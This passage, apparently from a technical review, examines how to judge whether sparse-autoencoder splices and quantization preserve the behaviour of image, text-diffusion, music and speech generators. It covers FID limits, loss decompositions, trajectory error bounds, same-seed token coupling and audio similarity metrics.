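| TIDE, default settings | 7.45 | 0.647 | 0.679 | 0.392 |
| TIDE at block 4 | 10.49 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.141 |
| TIDE at block 10 | 8.92 | 0.607 | 0.554 | 0.244 |
| TIDE at block 27 | 7.64 | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.352 |
| TIDE at block 28 | 7.34 | 0.672 | 0.657 | 0.349 |

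The results depend heavily on the layer, which the averages over 28 layers don't show. At block 4, FID rises by 3.19 and the score on complex prompts falls by two thirds. Huang and colleagues say FID rises least at block 27, although their table shows a smaller rise at block 28. They attribute the advantage of deep layers to richer semantics. Deep layers could also do better because an error made near the end passes through fewer layers that might amplify it.

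FID and alignment scores can also diverge. In FLUX, the transformer model that Shabalin and colleagues studied, TIDE barely raised FID, from 10.09 to 10.13, but lowered the colour score from 0.612 to 0.549 and the shape score from 0.583 to 0.505. As in a mild form of the cat-and-dog exchange, the pool of images hardly changes while individual images fit their prompts less well.

A nearly unchanged FID also does not show that the spliced model's images are distributed like the original's, because both FIDs measure distance to photographs. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so with FIDs of 7.30 for the original and 7.45 for the spliced model, the FID between the two models could be anything from almost 0 to $(\sqrt{7.30}+\sqrt{7.45})^2\approx 29.5$. Neither version of the paper compares images seed by seed.

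### What equal loss implies

The denoising loss has the same weakness as FID to photographs, and here the algebra is exact. Let $x_t$ be a noised image, $\epsilon$ the noise in it and $e(x_t)$ the model's prediction. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, explain that the best possible prediction is the average of all the noise that could have produced $x_t$, $e^*(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]$. Many clean images can lead to the same noised one, so even $e^*$ makes errors. For any predictor $e$,

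$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e(x_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert e^*(x_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}+\mathbb{E}\lVert e(x_t)-e^*(x_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because $\epsilon-e^*(x_t)$ averages to zero for any fixed $x_t$. The irreducible loss depends only on the data and the noise schedule, so it is the same for both models. Comparing the models' losses therefore means comparing their distances from $e^*$.

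Two models' predictions can be equally far from $e^*$ on opposite sides. For example, if the prediction is a single number whose ideal value is 0, the original model might predict $+0.1$ and the spliced model $-0.1$. Each adds 0.01 to the irreducible loss, so their losses are equal, but their predictions differ by 0.2, a squared difference of 0.04. With thousands of coordinates, predictions can differ in many more ways, because the spliced prediction can lie anywhere on a sphere around $e^*$ without changing the loss.

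If $R$ and $\hat R$ are the root-mean-square distances of the two models from $e^*$, the root-mean-square gap between the models is between $|\hat R-R|$ and $\hat R+R$. If the original model is perfect, $R=0$ and the rise in loss equals the squared gap. If the two losses are equal, the gap can be anywhere from 0 to $2R$, so the worse the original model is, the less equal loss shows about whether the models agree.

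Comparable losses can also hide large differences between models. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.20, the original model's loss is 0.21 and the spliced model's is 0.22. The total loss has risen by only 5 per cent, but the avoidable part has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, and the root-mean-square gap between the two models' predictions could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24. Training doesn't reveal how much of a loss is irreducible, so Xu and colleagues developed ways to estimate it from the dataset.

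A researcher comparing two models can avoid the problem by measuring the gap directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat e(x_t)-e(x_t)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat e$ is the spliced model's prediction. This needs no estimate of the irreducible loss, and it is zero only if the models agree on the inputs tested. It also uses the same passes through the network as the loss comparison, so cost is no reason to leave it out. The two measures are related by

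$$\underbrace{L(\hat e)-L(e)}_{\text{change in loss}}=\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat e-e\rVert^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\langle\hat e-e,\;e-e^*\rangle .$$

The last term is negative when the splice moves predictions toward the ideal. If it is large enough, the loss falls.

### A splice that lowers the loss

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) found such a fall in diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over a series of steps. These models are trained on real text with a random share of the tokens hidden. The loss is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct token. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs at six depths of two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and of two ordinary language models of similar size. They spliced in each SAE and measured the change in loss on held-out text, using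 the same masks before and after.

Splicing typically raised the loss in the ordinary models, but in the shallow layers of both diffusion models it lowered the loss when few features were active. Allowing more features steadily raised the explained variance and moved the change in loss back toward zero, so the sparsest dictionaries improved the loss the most while explaining the least variance.

Wang and colleagues call the change in loss "functional fidelity" and mark lower values as better. On that scale, a perfect copy of the original model scores zero and ranks below a spliced model that predicts the text better. For someone who wants to explain the original model, that improvement is a discrepancy, because the splice has removed something that affected the original's predictions, including its mistakes. The error term may have carried information that caused errors in later layers, or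 an SAE fitted to a large text corpus may pull activations toward values typical of such text. In either case, the features alone do not account for what the original model does.

A similar decomposition holds for cross-entropy, with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in place of squared distance. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at a masked position. The original model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the spliced model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Each model has a divergence of 0.020 from the ideal prediction, so their expected losses are equal. The divergence between the two models is 0.081, about four times as large, as in the squared-error example.

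One remedy is to compute the loss on text that the original model has generated. For an ordinary language model, the original is then the ideal predictor, so the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence of the spliced model from the original, which cannot be negative. This holds only approximately for a diffusion language model, because its predictions under different masks may not be consistent with a single distribution over texts. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 30-token answers from an instruction-tuned version of Dream to find out whether SAEs trained on the base model still worked after tuning. The SAEs still worked in the shallow and middle layers, but at the deepest layer the base model's SAE raised the loss much more than one trained on the tuned model.

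### From prediction gaps to different outputs

Even a direct measurement of the gap concerns a single step, while a generator takes many. Let $v(x,s)$ be the velocity with which a deterministic sampler moves the image $x$ at time $s$, from noise at $s=0$ to the finished picture at $s=1$, and let $\hat v$ be the spliced model's velocity. Start both from the same seed and call the two trajectories $x_s$ and $\hat x_s$. The distance between them grows at a rate of at most

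$$\lVert\hat v(\hat x_s,s)-\hat v(x_s,s)\rVert+\lVert\hat v(x_s,s)-v(x_s,s)\rVert .$$

The left-hand term is the spliced model's response to the drift that has already occurred, and the right-hand term is the new error. If $\hat v$ changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), then Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on differential equations, gives

$$\lVert\hat x_1-x_1\rVert\le\int_0^1\exp\Big(\int_s^1L_u\,du\Big)\,\lVert\hat v(x_s,s)-v(x_s,s)\rVert\,ds .$$

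*Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) proves a bound with such an exponential factor on the Wasserstein distance between a learned model's output distribution and its target distribution. The Lipschitz constant in this bound is that of the learned velocity, as *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) points out. For a splice, the original model's output distribution replaces the target. The proof pairs trajectories by seed, so it bounds the same-seed distance and therefore, by the coupling inequality, the distance between the distributions.

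The exponential makes the bound very loose in many cases, so a large bound is not evidence of a large difference. For example, if the original's state stays at 0 for one seed and the spliced velocity is $0.01+5x$, the error on the original's trajectory is always 0.01, and the spliced trajectory ends at $0.01(e^5-1)/5\approx0.29$, which equals the bound. If the spliced velocity is instead $0.01-5x$, the error on the original's trajectory and the Lipschitz constant are unchanged, so the bound is too, but the spliced trajectory ends at 0.002 because the velocity now pulls the state back. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a milder bound for distributions that satisfy a relaxed form of log-concavity (roughly, not too far from a single smooth peak). This bound removes an amplification of the learning error that grew with the number of sampling steps.

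A change in velocity can leave the distribution unchanged, as in the earlier example, where it only rotates a round cloud of outputs.

Image generators also use guidance, which can amplify prediction gaps and is not included in the denoising loss. In Yeung and colleagues' setup, Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them as $7.5\,e_{\text{prompt}}-6.5\,e_{\text{empty}}$. If the splice shifts both predictions equally, the combined prediction shifts by the same amount. If the two shifts are uncorrelated and of equal size, the combined shift is about ten times as large as either one. It is therefore better to measure the gap after guidance.

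### Stochastic samplers

When the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, a different argument applies. Write the original's motion as $dx=b(x,s)\,ds+g_s\,dW$, where $b$ is the drift, $dW$ the random noise and $g_s$ its strength. The spliced model has drift $\hat b$ and the same noise strength. Girsanov's theorem compares the probabilities that the two models give to whole trajectories. Under regularity conditions,

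$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)\;\le\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\frac{\lVert\hat b(x_s,s)-b(x_s,s)\rVert^2}{g_s^2}\,ds ,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of finished outputs and $x_s$ follows the original model. The right side is the divergence between the distributions of trajectories, and the outputs, as the endpoints of the trajectories, cannot diverge more. No exponential appears, because the noise blurs the two models' paths together. With $g_s=0$ there is no blurring and the bound is infinite. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) accordingly notes that the argument carries over only in part to deterministic flows.

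In a sampler with finitely many steps, each step adds to a bound on the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. The amount added is the squared gap between their mean predictions for the next state, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. If the squared gap is 0.001 of that variance at each of 50 steps, the divergence is at most 0.025. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs, such as all pictures of terriers, then changes by at most $\sqrt{0.025/2}$, or 11 percentage points. But the squared gap is a sum over all coordinates, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on arrays of 16,384 numbers. The typical error per coordinate would therefore have to be about 1/4,000 of the noise's standard deviation. With errors of 1/100, the bound on the divergence is about 41, which is too large to rule out any change in probability. For a real splice, this bound will often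 be too weak to be useful.

Girsanov's theorem bounds only the difference between distributions. If both models receive the same noise draws, the noise cancels from the difference between their trajectories, so the Grönwall bound, with its exponential, again applies to the same-seed distance. A stochastic generator may therefore pass a test that compares distributions even though the same-seed outputs have drifted apart. In token models, a single different choice changes the input to every later step.

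### Whose trajectories to measure on

Both bounds use the error on the original model's trajectories. Exchanging the two models' roles gives a Grönwall bound that uses the original's Lipschitz constant and the errors on the spliced model's trajectories, and a Girsanov bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$. The denoising loss instead uses real images with fresh noise added. These noisy images have the same distribution as the original's intermediate states only if the original is ideal and samples without guidance or discretization error.

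*On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) separates the modular error, which a step makes when its input is correct, from the cumulative error, which it inherits from all earlier steps. *Consistent Diffusion* (2024) reports that, in image restoration, ordinary training minimizes the modular error well but controls the cumulative error poorly. In the example with velocity $0.01+5x$, the modular error is 0.01 at every point of the original model's trajectory. On the spliced model's own trajectory, the gap between the two velocities grows from 0.01 to 1.48. An SAE trained on noised real images, as in TIDE, may add to the problem by reconstructing activations less accurately once the generator has drifted to states unlike those images.

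A diffusion language model's accuracy can depend heavily on which states its sampler visits. Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 grade-school mathematics questions and changed only the order in which it filled the masked positions. Accuracy was 8 per cent with a random order and 59 per cent when the most certain positions came first, although the network, and hence its denoising loss, was the same in both cases.

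Yeung and colleagues provide the closest measurement of the two conditions for SAE features. In the six-point experiment described earlier, their dictionary, ReSAE, encodes the first activation and then only what the linear predictor misses. With $W_i$ and $b_i$ the predictor's weights and bias and $\hat r_i$ the decoded remainder, they rebuilt the activation at point $i$ in two ways:

$$\hat a_i=W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i+\hat r_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat a_i=W_i\,\hat a_{i-1}+b_i+\hat r_i .$$

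The version on the left gets a correct input at each step, much as in the denoising loss, and has an explained variance of 0.76. The version on the right uses its own previous reconstruction as input, as a generator does, and has an explained variance of 0.47.

Much of the 0.76 comes from the true previous activation. The linear predictor explains 0.67 without any features, so the sparse code accounts for about 29 per cent of what the predictor leaves unexplained. Changing the test also reverses the ranking of the dictionaries. An SAE trained on the raw activations of all six points explains 0.72 when it receives the true previous activation, less than ReSAE. When the whole trajectory must come from the code, it explains 0.58, more than ReSAE's 0.47.

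The inherited errors did not grow exponentially in this experiment. ReSAE's explained variance was 0.51 at the first point and about 0.46 at the other five. But the linear predictor is a stand-in for the denoising network, and Yeung and colleagues did not feed the rebuilt activations back into Stable Diffusion. To test whether the network damps or amplifies such errors, one could run the spliced model twice from each seed, once with the original's state restored before every step and once without. One would then compare how far the predictions in each run differ from the original's.

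## Music and speech generators: what a shared seed means when tokens are sampled

Unlike a diffusion model, a token model computes an explicit probability for every next token, so a researcher can compare the original and spliced models' probabilities exactly at each step. Same-seed comparisons are harder to interpret, because two models with almost identical probabilities can produce different tokens from the same random numbers. Researchers have trained SAEs on two audio generators of this kind, MusicGen for music and CosyVoice3 for speech, mainly to find features and steer with them.

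### MusicGen: steering with the error term in place

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk et al., 2023) introduced MusicGen, a transformer that generates music from a text description. Its tokens come from EnCodec, a separate network that compresses each second of audio into 50 frames of four tokens each. Each of the four tokens has its own codebook of 2,048 entries. The first token approximates the frame, and each later token encodes the remaining error. MusicGen samples four tokens per step, staggered across frames, so a step produces the first token of the current frame, the second token of the previous frame, and so on.

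In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of a small and a large MusicGen model. They collected activations by running about 160,000 existing clips through the models without text prompts. Their largest dictionaries have 65,536 features, of which at most 32 or 100 are active at once. Across all dictionaries, 4,697 features were active in 1 to 25 per cent of the validation tracks. Some responded to taiko drums or baroque harpsichord, and others to a single sustained note on any instrument.

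Singh and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction to the intact activation, so they kept the error term and their unsteered baseline was the original model. They don't report the explained variance of their SAEs or any music generated from a reconstruction. Their experiments therefore don't test sufficiency under either standard of fidelity.

To test whether the features affect the music, Singh and colleagues generated a clip for each feature at full steering strength from the prompt "Simple melody" and compared it with the unsteered clip from the same seed. They used CLAP, a model that embeds audio and text in a common space, to measure how closely each clip resembled the recordings that activate the feature most. Steering raised the similarity for 268 of 1,071 features, or 25 per cent. It lowered the similarity or left it unchanged for the rest, perhaps because full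 strength spoils the music.

In a listening study, ten people tried to pick the clip that best matched an example of the target sound. They chose the steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, the unsteered clip in 17, and a clip steered by the same amount in a random direction in 17. The study drew on the 50 most steerable features, so it shows that some features have an audible effect, but not how many do.

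### CosyVoice3: steering through the reconstruction

CosyVoice3 reads a text aloud in the voice of a sample recording. A language model with about half a billion parameters generates 25 speech tokens a second, and then a flow-matching model and a vocoder turn the tokens into sound. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model's residual stream. Each SAE has 16,384 features, 50 of which are active per token.

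Explained variance is between 0.97 and 0.99 in layers 0 to 8, falls to a minimum of 0.82 at layer 20, and recovers to 0.945 at layer 23, the last layer. At layer 4 it is slightly higher for speech positions than for text positions (0.992 against 0.986), but at layer 20 it is 0.080 lower for speech. Koriagin and colleagues measured the variance of each token type around that type's own mean. With a common mean, an SAE could gain explained variance just by distinguishing text from speech. They steered at layer 20, where nearly three quarters of the features respond mainly to speech.

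Their steering method differs from the one used on MusicGen. At each speech position, they encode the activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$, shift the chosen strengths and decode the result:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,s\odot\bar Z,\qquad \hat h'=W^{\mathrm{dec}}z'+b^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $s$ marks the chosen features and their signs, and $\bar Z$ holds a typical activation for each. The decoded vector replaces the whole activation, which drops the error term. With $\alpha=0$ the procedure is a plain splice. (In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) also decode their edits through the SAE, but they edit the compressed audio itself rather than a generator's activations.)

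Editing one feature raised a classifier's probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Editing another moved the probability of a male voice from 0.629 to 0.944 in one direction and to 0.063 in the other. Editing a feature for speech rate changed the voiced duration from 3.96 seconds to 10.57 or 2.75 seconds.

Koriagin and colleagues do not specify whether the baseline values of 0.015, 0.629 and 3.96 come from the original model or from the spliced model with $\alpha=0$. If they come from the original, each measured effect combines the change in the feature with the loss of the error term. This matters little for voice and speech rate, because steering in either direction drops the error term but the results move in opposite directions. They report only one direction for laughter, so the effect of the splice alone is unknown. If the baseline values come from the spliced model, a comparison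 with the original is missing.

Either way, adding the other baseline would give a modest distribution-level test. If the two unsteered models produced similar rates of laughter, proportions of male voices and durations over the same 40 voices and 10 texts, the features would account for those averages. Comparing individual recordings would also require fixing the noise in the flow-matching stage, which can change the sound even when the speech tokens are identical. The splice also acts on the activations of the sample recording, so the error term it discards may include details of the speaker's voice.

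### Comparing the models on a fixed prefix

Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, the original model has a next-token distribution $p_t$ and the spliced model has a distribution $q_t$. Their total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_t,q_t)=\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p_t(i)-q_t(i)\rvert,$$

is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. Since both lists of probabilities are available in full, one can compute it exactly.

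The comparison extends to whole clips. The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if $P_x$ and $Q_x$ are the distributions of token sequences for prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_x\Vert Q_x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_x}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(p_t\Vert q_t).$$

Researchers can estimate the right side by generating clips with the original model, running both models over them and adding up the divergences. The only sampling error comes from the choice of clips. The formula is an equality here because every token is part of the output. For stochastic diffusion samplers, the corresponding sum gave only an upper bound, because the intermediate states don't appear in the output. The estimate tests the per-prompt standard without an embedding or paired outputs. Some researchers train the dictionary to keep this divergence small, a method that comes from work on language models.

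The comparison should use the distributions the model samples from. MusicGen applies guidance of strength 3 to its logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities, and then samples from the 250 most probable tokens. If a token ranks 250th for the original model but 251st for the spliced one, the spliced model can never draw it. The KL divergence is then infinite, however rare the token was. Total variation distance is the safer measure after truncation because it changes only slightly in such cases.

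One should also run the comparison on clips from the spliced model. If that model sometimes gets stuck repeating a bar of music, a test on the original model's clips may barely detect the problem, because those clips will rarely contain the repetition.

### Turning random numbers into tokens

A same-seed comparison depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Inverse-CDF sampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sampler then draws a uniform random number $u$ and picks the token whose segment contains it.

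Suppose that all 2,048 tokens in a codebook are equally likely, each with a probability of about 0.00049, and that the splice moves 0.0004 of probability from the first token to the last. The total variation distance is 0.0004. But the first segment is now narrower, so each of the 2,047 boundaries between tokens moves left by 0.0004. The two models choose different tokens whenever $u$ falls in a strip that a boundary has crossed, which happens with probability

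$$2{,}047\times0.0004\approx0.82.$$

About 82 per cent of draws change, although the distributions are almost the same. If the splice had moved the same probability from the first token to the second, only one boundary would have moved and 0.04 per cent of draws would have changed. The share of draws that change therefore depends on how the codebook happens to number its tokens.

Inverse-CDF sampling is a sensible way to pair two distributions of quantities such as height or temperature, because no other coupling gives a smaller average distance between the paired values. In the example, that average is 0.82 steps along the token list, but token numbers are only labels, and neighbouring numbers may not represent similar sounds.

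Gumbel-max sampling avoids this dependence on order by using a separate random number for each token. It adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to each log probability and selects the token with the largest sum. Equivalently, one can draw an exponential random number $E_i$ for each token and select the largest ratio $p_i/E_i$. When both models use the same noise, they both select token $i$ if every rival $j$ has $E_j>E_i\max(p_j/p_i,\,q_j/q_i)$. This gives

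$$\Pr(\text{both select }i)=\frac{1}{\sum_j\max(p_j/p_i,\;q_j/q_i)}\;\ge\;\frac{\min(p_i,q_i)}{1+\mathrm{TV}}.$$

The inequality holds because the sum over all tokens of the larger of $p_j$ and $q_j$ is $1+\mathrm{TV}$, and the sum of the smaller is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. The models therefore disagree with probability at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}/(1+\mathrm{TV})$. In the example they disagree in 0.08 per cent of draws, about twice the total variation distance.

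The maximal coupling makes disagreement as rare as possible. The original model draws a token $i$ from $p$, and the spliced model accepts it with probability $\min(1,q_i/p_i)$. If the spliced model rejects the token, it draws another from those whose probability the splice has raised, in proportion to the increase. The probability that both models produce $i$ is $\min(p_i,q_i)$. No coupling can do better, because one of the models produces $i$ with only that probability. The disagreement rate is exactly the total variation distance, 0.04 per cent in the example. However, the spliced model needs the original's probabilities at every step, so the coupling is a way to compare two models, not a seed that each could use on its own.

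MusicGen's released code draws tokens with a multinomial sampling function. The function's name identifies the distribution but not how random numbers are turned into tokens. PyTorch, the library MusicGen is built on, includes text-generation code that draws exponential noise for each candidate token, which is equivalent to Gumbel-max sampling. A researcher should check which method the installed version uses and whether both models draw noise in the same order and batch layout. If the order or layout differs, the same seed may give the two models different noise.

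The example of 2,048 equally likely tokens is idealized, since MusicGen samples from at most 250 and their probabilities differ. With 250 equally likely tokens, moving 0.0004 of probability from the first to the last would change about 10 per cent of inverse-CDF draws, which is still about 250 times the total variation distance.

### From one token to a ten-second clip

Small disagreement rates add up over a clip. Suppose the two models disagree with probability 0.001 at each token for as long as their earlier tokens match. A ten-second MusicGen clip has 2,000 tokens, so the probability that the clips match throughout is $0.999^{2000}\approx0.14$. About 86 per cent of clips would diverge, and half of all clips would do so within the first 3.5 seconds. At the same rate per token, only 22 per cent of ten-second CosyVoice3 clips would diverge, because they have 250 tokens each.

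If the shift of 0.0004 from the codebook example occurs at every token, the sampling method changes the result considerably:

| Sampling method | Tokens that differ on a shared prefix | Ten-second clips that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CDF | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.08% | 80% |
| Maximal coupling | 0.04% | 55% |

Once the models sample different tokens, they continue from different prefixes. A changed token in the fourth codebook may be inaudible on its own, but it becomes part of the input to every later step and could lead to a different melody. The clips might also converge again if the later probabilities hardly depend on that token. It is therefore useful to report when the clips first diverge and how different they sound afterwards.

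Most clips can diverge even when the distributions of clips are very close. Suppose that at every step the splice multiplies the probabilities of some tokens by 1.002 and those of the rest by 0.998, with each group making up half of the total probability. The total variation distance is 0.001 per token, so 86 per cent of clips diverge even with the maximal coupling at every token. But the KL divergence is only about 0.000002 per token, or 0.004 for the whole clip. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any property of the clip, such as containing a saxophone, changes by at most 4.5 percentage points. A coupling of whole clips could therefore make more than 95 per cent of pairs identical. Coupling token by token leaves far fewer pairs identical because each token is chosen without taking later ones into account.

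Total variation per token can also understate a difference. Moving 0.0004 of probability from the first of 2,048 equally likely tokens to the last gives a smaller total variation distance than the slight change to every token. But its KL divergence is 0.00054, about 270 times as large, because the splice removes most of the first token's probability. Over 2,000 tokens the divergence is about 1.1, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of an event to change by as much as 74 percentage points.

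The rapid divergence also explains why the random-direction control in the study by Singh and colleagues matters. Almost any disturbance of the activations will soon produce a different clip from the same seed, so a difference between the steered and unsteered clips is not evidence that the feature has its supposed meaning.

### When the original model does not repeat itself

Even the original model sometimes gives different outputs for the same prompt and seed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. On a GPU, that order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the model processes together. When a model runs on a shared server, the batch size varies with other people's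 requests.

The effect appears even when the model always takes the most probable token, which uses no random numbers. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post on the lab's work, reports one such test on a language model, in which 1,000 requests produced 80 different answers. All of the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens.

Rounding can matter for sampled music too. In float16, the number format that Copet and colleagues used in training, consecutive values between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. Moving a logit in this range by one step changes the probability of its token by about 0.8 per cent relative to the others. In the earlier example, changes of 0.2 per cent made 86 per cent of clips diverge.

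According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's forward pass gives identical results when it processes exactly the same batch again, although a different GPU or software version may change them. Running both models on the same machine with a fixed batch size therefore removes much of the problem. To measure what remains, one can run the original model twice under the conditions of the comparison and count how often the two runs' clips diverge.

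Another control is to splice in $\hat h$ and add the error term back. This restores $h$ except for rounding, so any divergence comes from rounding in the splicing code. If the clips diverge about as soon as they do without the error term, the same-seed test can't show whether the features cause the divergence. Comparing probabilities on a fixed prefix is less sensitive to rounding, because an error at one step can't change the tokens that follow.

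### Measuring how different two clips sound

Once two clips have diverged, the share of matching tokens is a poor guide to how different they sound. Comparing the waveforms directly doesn't solve this, because two waves can sound alike without lining up. Consider a steady tone $s$ and a copy $\hat s$ that a quarter of a cycle separates from it. At 1,000 Hz, this is a delay of a quarter of a millisecond, which a listener who hears the tones one after the other won't notice. Signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in its simplest form, is

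$$10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2}\ \text{decibels}.$$

For the shifted tone, the error has twice the energy of the signal, so the SDR is about −3 decibels. Complete silence scores higher, at 0 decibels.

A spectrogram distance divides both clips into short overlapping windows and compares how much energy they contain at each frequency. If it uses only the magnitudes, the shifted tone matches the original almost perfectly. Researchers often combine several window lengths, because long windows distinguish close pitches and short windows locate drum hits. But the distance still compares the same moments in both clips, so it will be large if the spliced model plays the same melody half a second late.

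Brigante, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, evaluated a music autoencoder, a network that compresses recordings and reconstructs them. They prioritize perceptual metrics (CLAP similarity and a listening test) and a distributional one, the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which is the audio counterpart of FID. They treat SDR and spectrogram distance as diagnostics because they think these sample-exact metrics penalize inaudible phase changes. CLAP similarity compares each recording with its own reconstruction, so it can serve as a same-seed metric for a splice.

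Listening tests support ranking SDR low. SAME-S, a small autoencoder, has a higher scale-invariant SDR than Stable Audio Open (9.6 decibels against 6.2), but listeners in a test by SAME-S's own developers scored it lower (66.1 points against 73.3). In a test by Brigante and colleagues, 21 listeners scored SAGE at 81.6 and the larger SAME-L at 81.8, although SAME-L's SDR was about twice as high on most of the datasets. Brigante and colleagues' ranking favours SAGE, which leads on nearly all the metrics they prioritize and trails on SDR, but the SAME-S result doesn't depend on SAGE.

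CLAP similarity has the opposite weakness, since it may miss differences that a listener would notice. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained a diffusion model to reconstruct five-second clips of music from their CLAP embeddings. They then tried to match each reconstruction to its original by ranking 26,367 original clips by similarity in the latent space of an audio autoencoder. The correct original ranked first in 0.6 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 3.4 per cent. Random guessing would put it in the top ten in 0.04 per cent of cases, so the embedding retains some information specific to the clip, but not much.

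Reconstructions from compressed embeddings such as CLAP's tended to keep the timbre and the mix of instruments, but exact pitch and timing could be wrong. On average, the original and its reconstruction shared 75 per cent of their ten most likely musical tags. Glytsos and McFee note that a failure may also be due to the decoder's limits, so the embedding may contain more than the test shows. Still, a high CLAP similarity between an original clip and a spliced one is weak evidence that they share a melody. When each second had its own embedding, the correct original was in the top ten in 9.1 per cent of cases, so shorter windows should make a same-seed comparison more sensitive to timing.

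Glytsos and McFee also measured the similarity of 200,000 random pairs of different clips. Most reconstructions were more similar to their originals than the paired clips were to each other, which shows that the reconstructions retained some information about the particular recording. For a spliced generator, random pairs would be too lenient a baseline. Pairs from different seeds are a stricter one, because two clips of "slow jazz piano" will usually be more alike than a random pair even if their seeds differ.

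## Compressed image generators: three reference points for one substitution

Researchers who compress image generators have to choose between the same standards as researchers who splice in SAEs, and they have published many more results. Their usual method is quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Post-training Quantization with Progressive Calibration and Activation Relaxing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard rule for rounding a number $w$:

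$$w_q=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s)+z,\;q_{\min},\;q_{\max}\big).$$

Here $s$ is the spacing of the grid, $z$ shifts it, and the clip keeps the result within the available integers. Four bits allow 16 integers. With $s=0.1$ and $z=0$, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, which represents 0.2. Many methods round activations as well as weights. Like a splice, rounding activations replaces $h$ with a nearby $\hat h$, but this $\hat h$ lies on a grid instead of being a sum of a few features.

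One can judge the compressed model against three references. The oldest practice is to compute the FID between its images and real ones, then compare the score with the original model's. Another is to compute the FID directly between the two models' images. A third is to compare the two images that the models generate from each seed, usually with LPIPS.

### The case against real photographs

Tang and colleagues quantized Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and generated images for 5,000 COCO captions. They computed the FID to both the COCO photographs and the full-precision model's images, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. PCR is their method, and PTQ4DM is an earlier one. The PCR rows use 10-bit activations in the most sensitive fifth of the denoising steps.

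| Model | Bits (weights/activations) | FID to photographs | FID to full-precision images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 32/32 | 27.50 | 0.00 | 26.46 |
| PTQ4DM | 8/8 | 28.00 | 14.60 | 26.33 |
| PCR | 8/8 | 25.83 | 8.35 | 26.47 |
| PCR | 4/8 | 22.04 | 14.25 | 26.48 |
| SDXL, original | 32/32 | 27.28 | 0.00 | 26.44 |
| PCR | 8/8 | 26.16 | 12.00 | 24.05 |
| PCR | 4/8 | 24.27 | 18.27 | 23.85 |

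PCR improves both generators' FID against COCO photographs, and 4-bit weights improve it more than 8-bit weights do. Tang and colleagues show example images in which quality follows the opposite pattern. SDXL's CLIP score also falls by more than two points, so its compressed versions follow their prompts less well even though their FID is better. The researchers attribute this to a gap between generated images and photographs. The generators produce styles and false details that COCO lacks, so a change that happens to move the images toward COCO lowers the FID even if it makes them worse.

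PCR's 8-bit version has a better direct FID than its 4-bit version in both generators. The versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have nearly the same CLIP score, although their direct FIDs range from 8.35 to 14.60.

Two scores against photographs also say little about the distance between the models, as the triangle inequality showed for TIDE. If both models have an FID of 20 to real images, the FID between them can lie anywhere from 0 to

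$$(\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{20})^2=80.$$

The FID between the two models reaches 80 if, for example, both sets of embeddings have the same covariance as the photographs' but their means lie $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ units from the photographs' mean in opposite directions. If the displacements are at right angles, the FID is 40. For SDXL and its 8-bit version, which score 27.28 and 26.16 against photographs, the FID between the models could be anywhere from 0.01 to 107. The measured value is 12.00.

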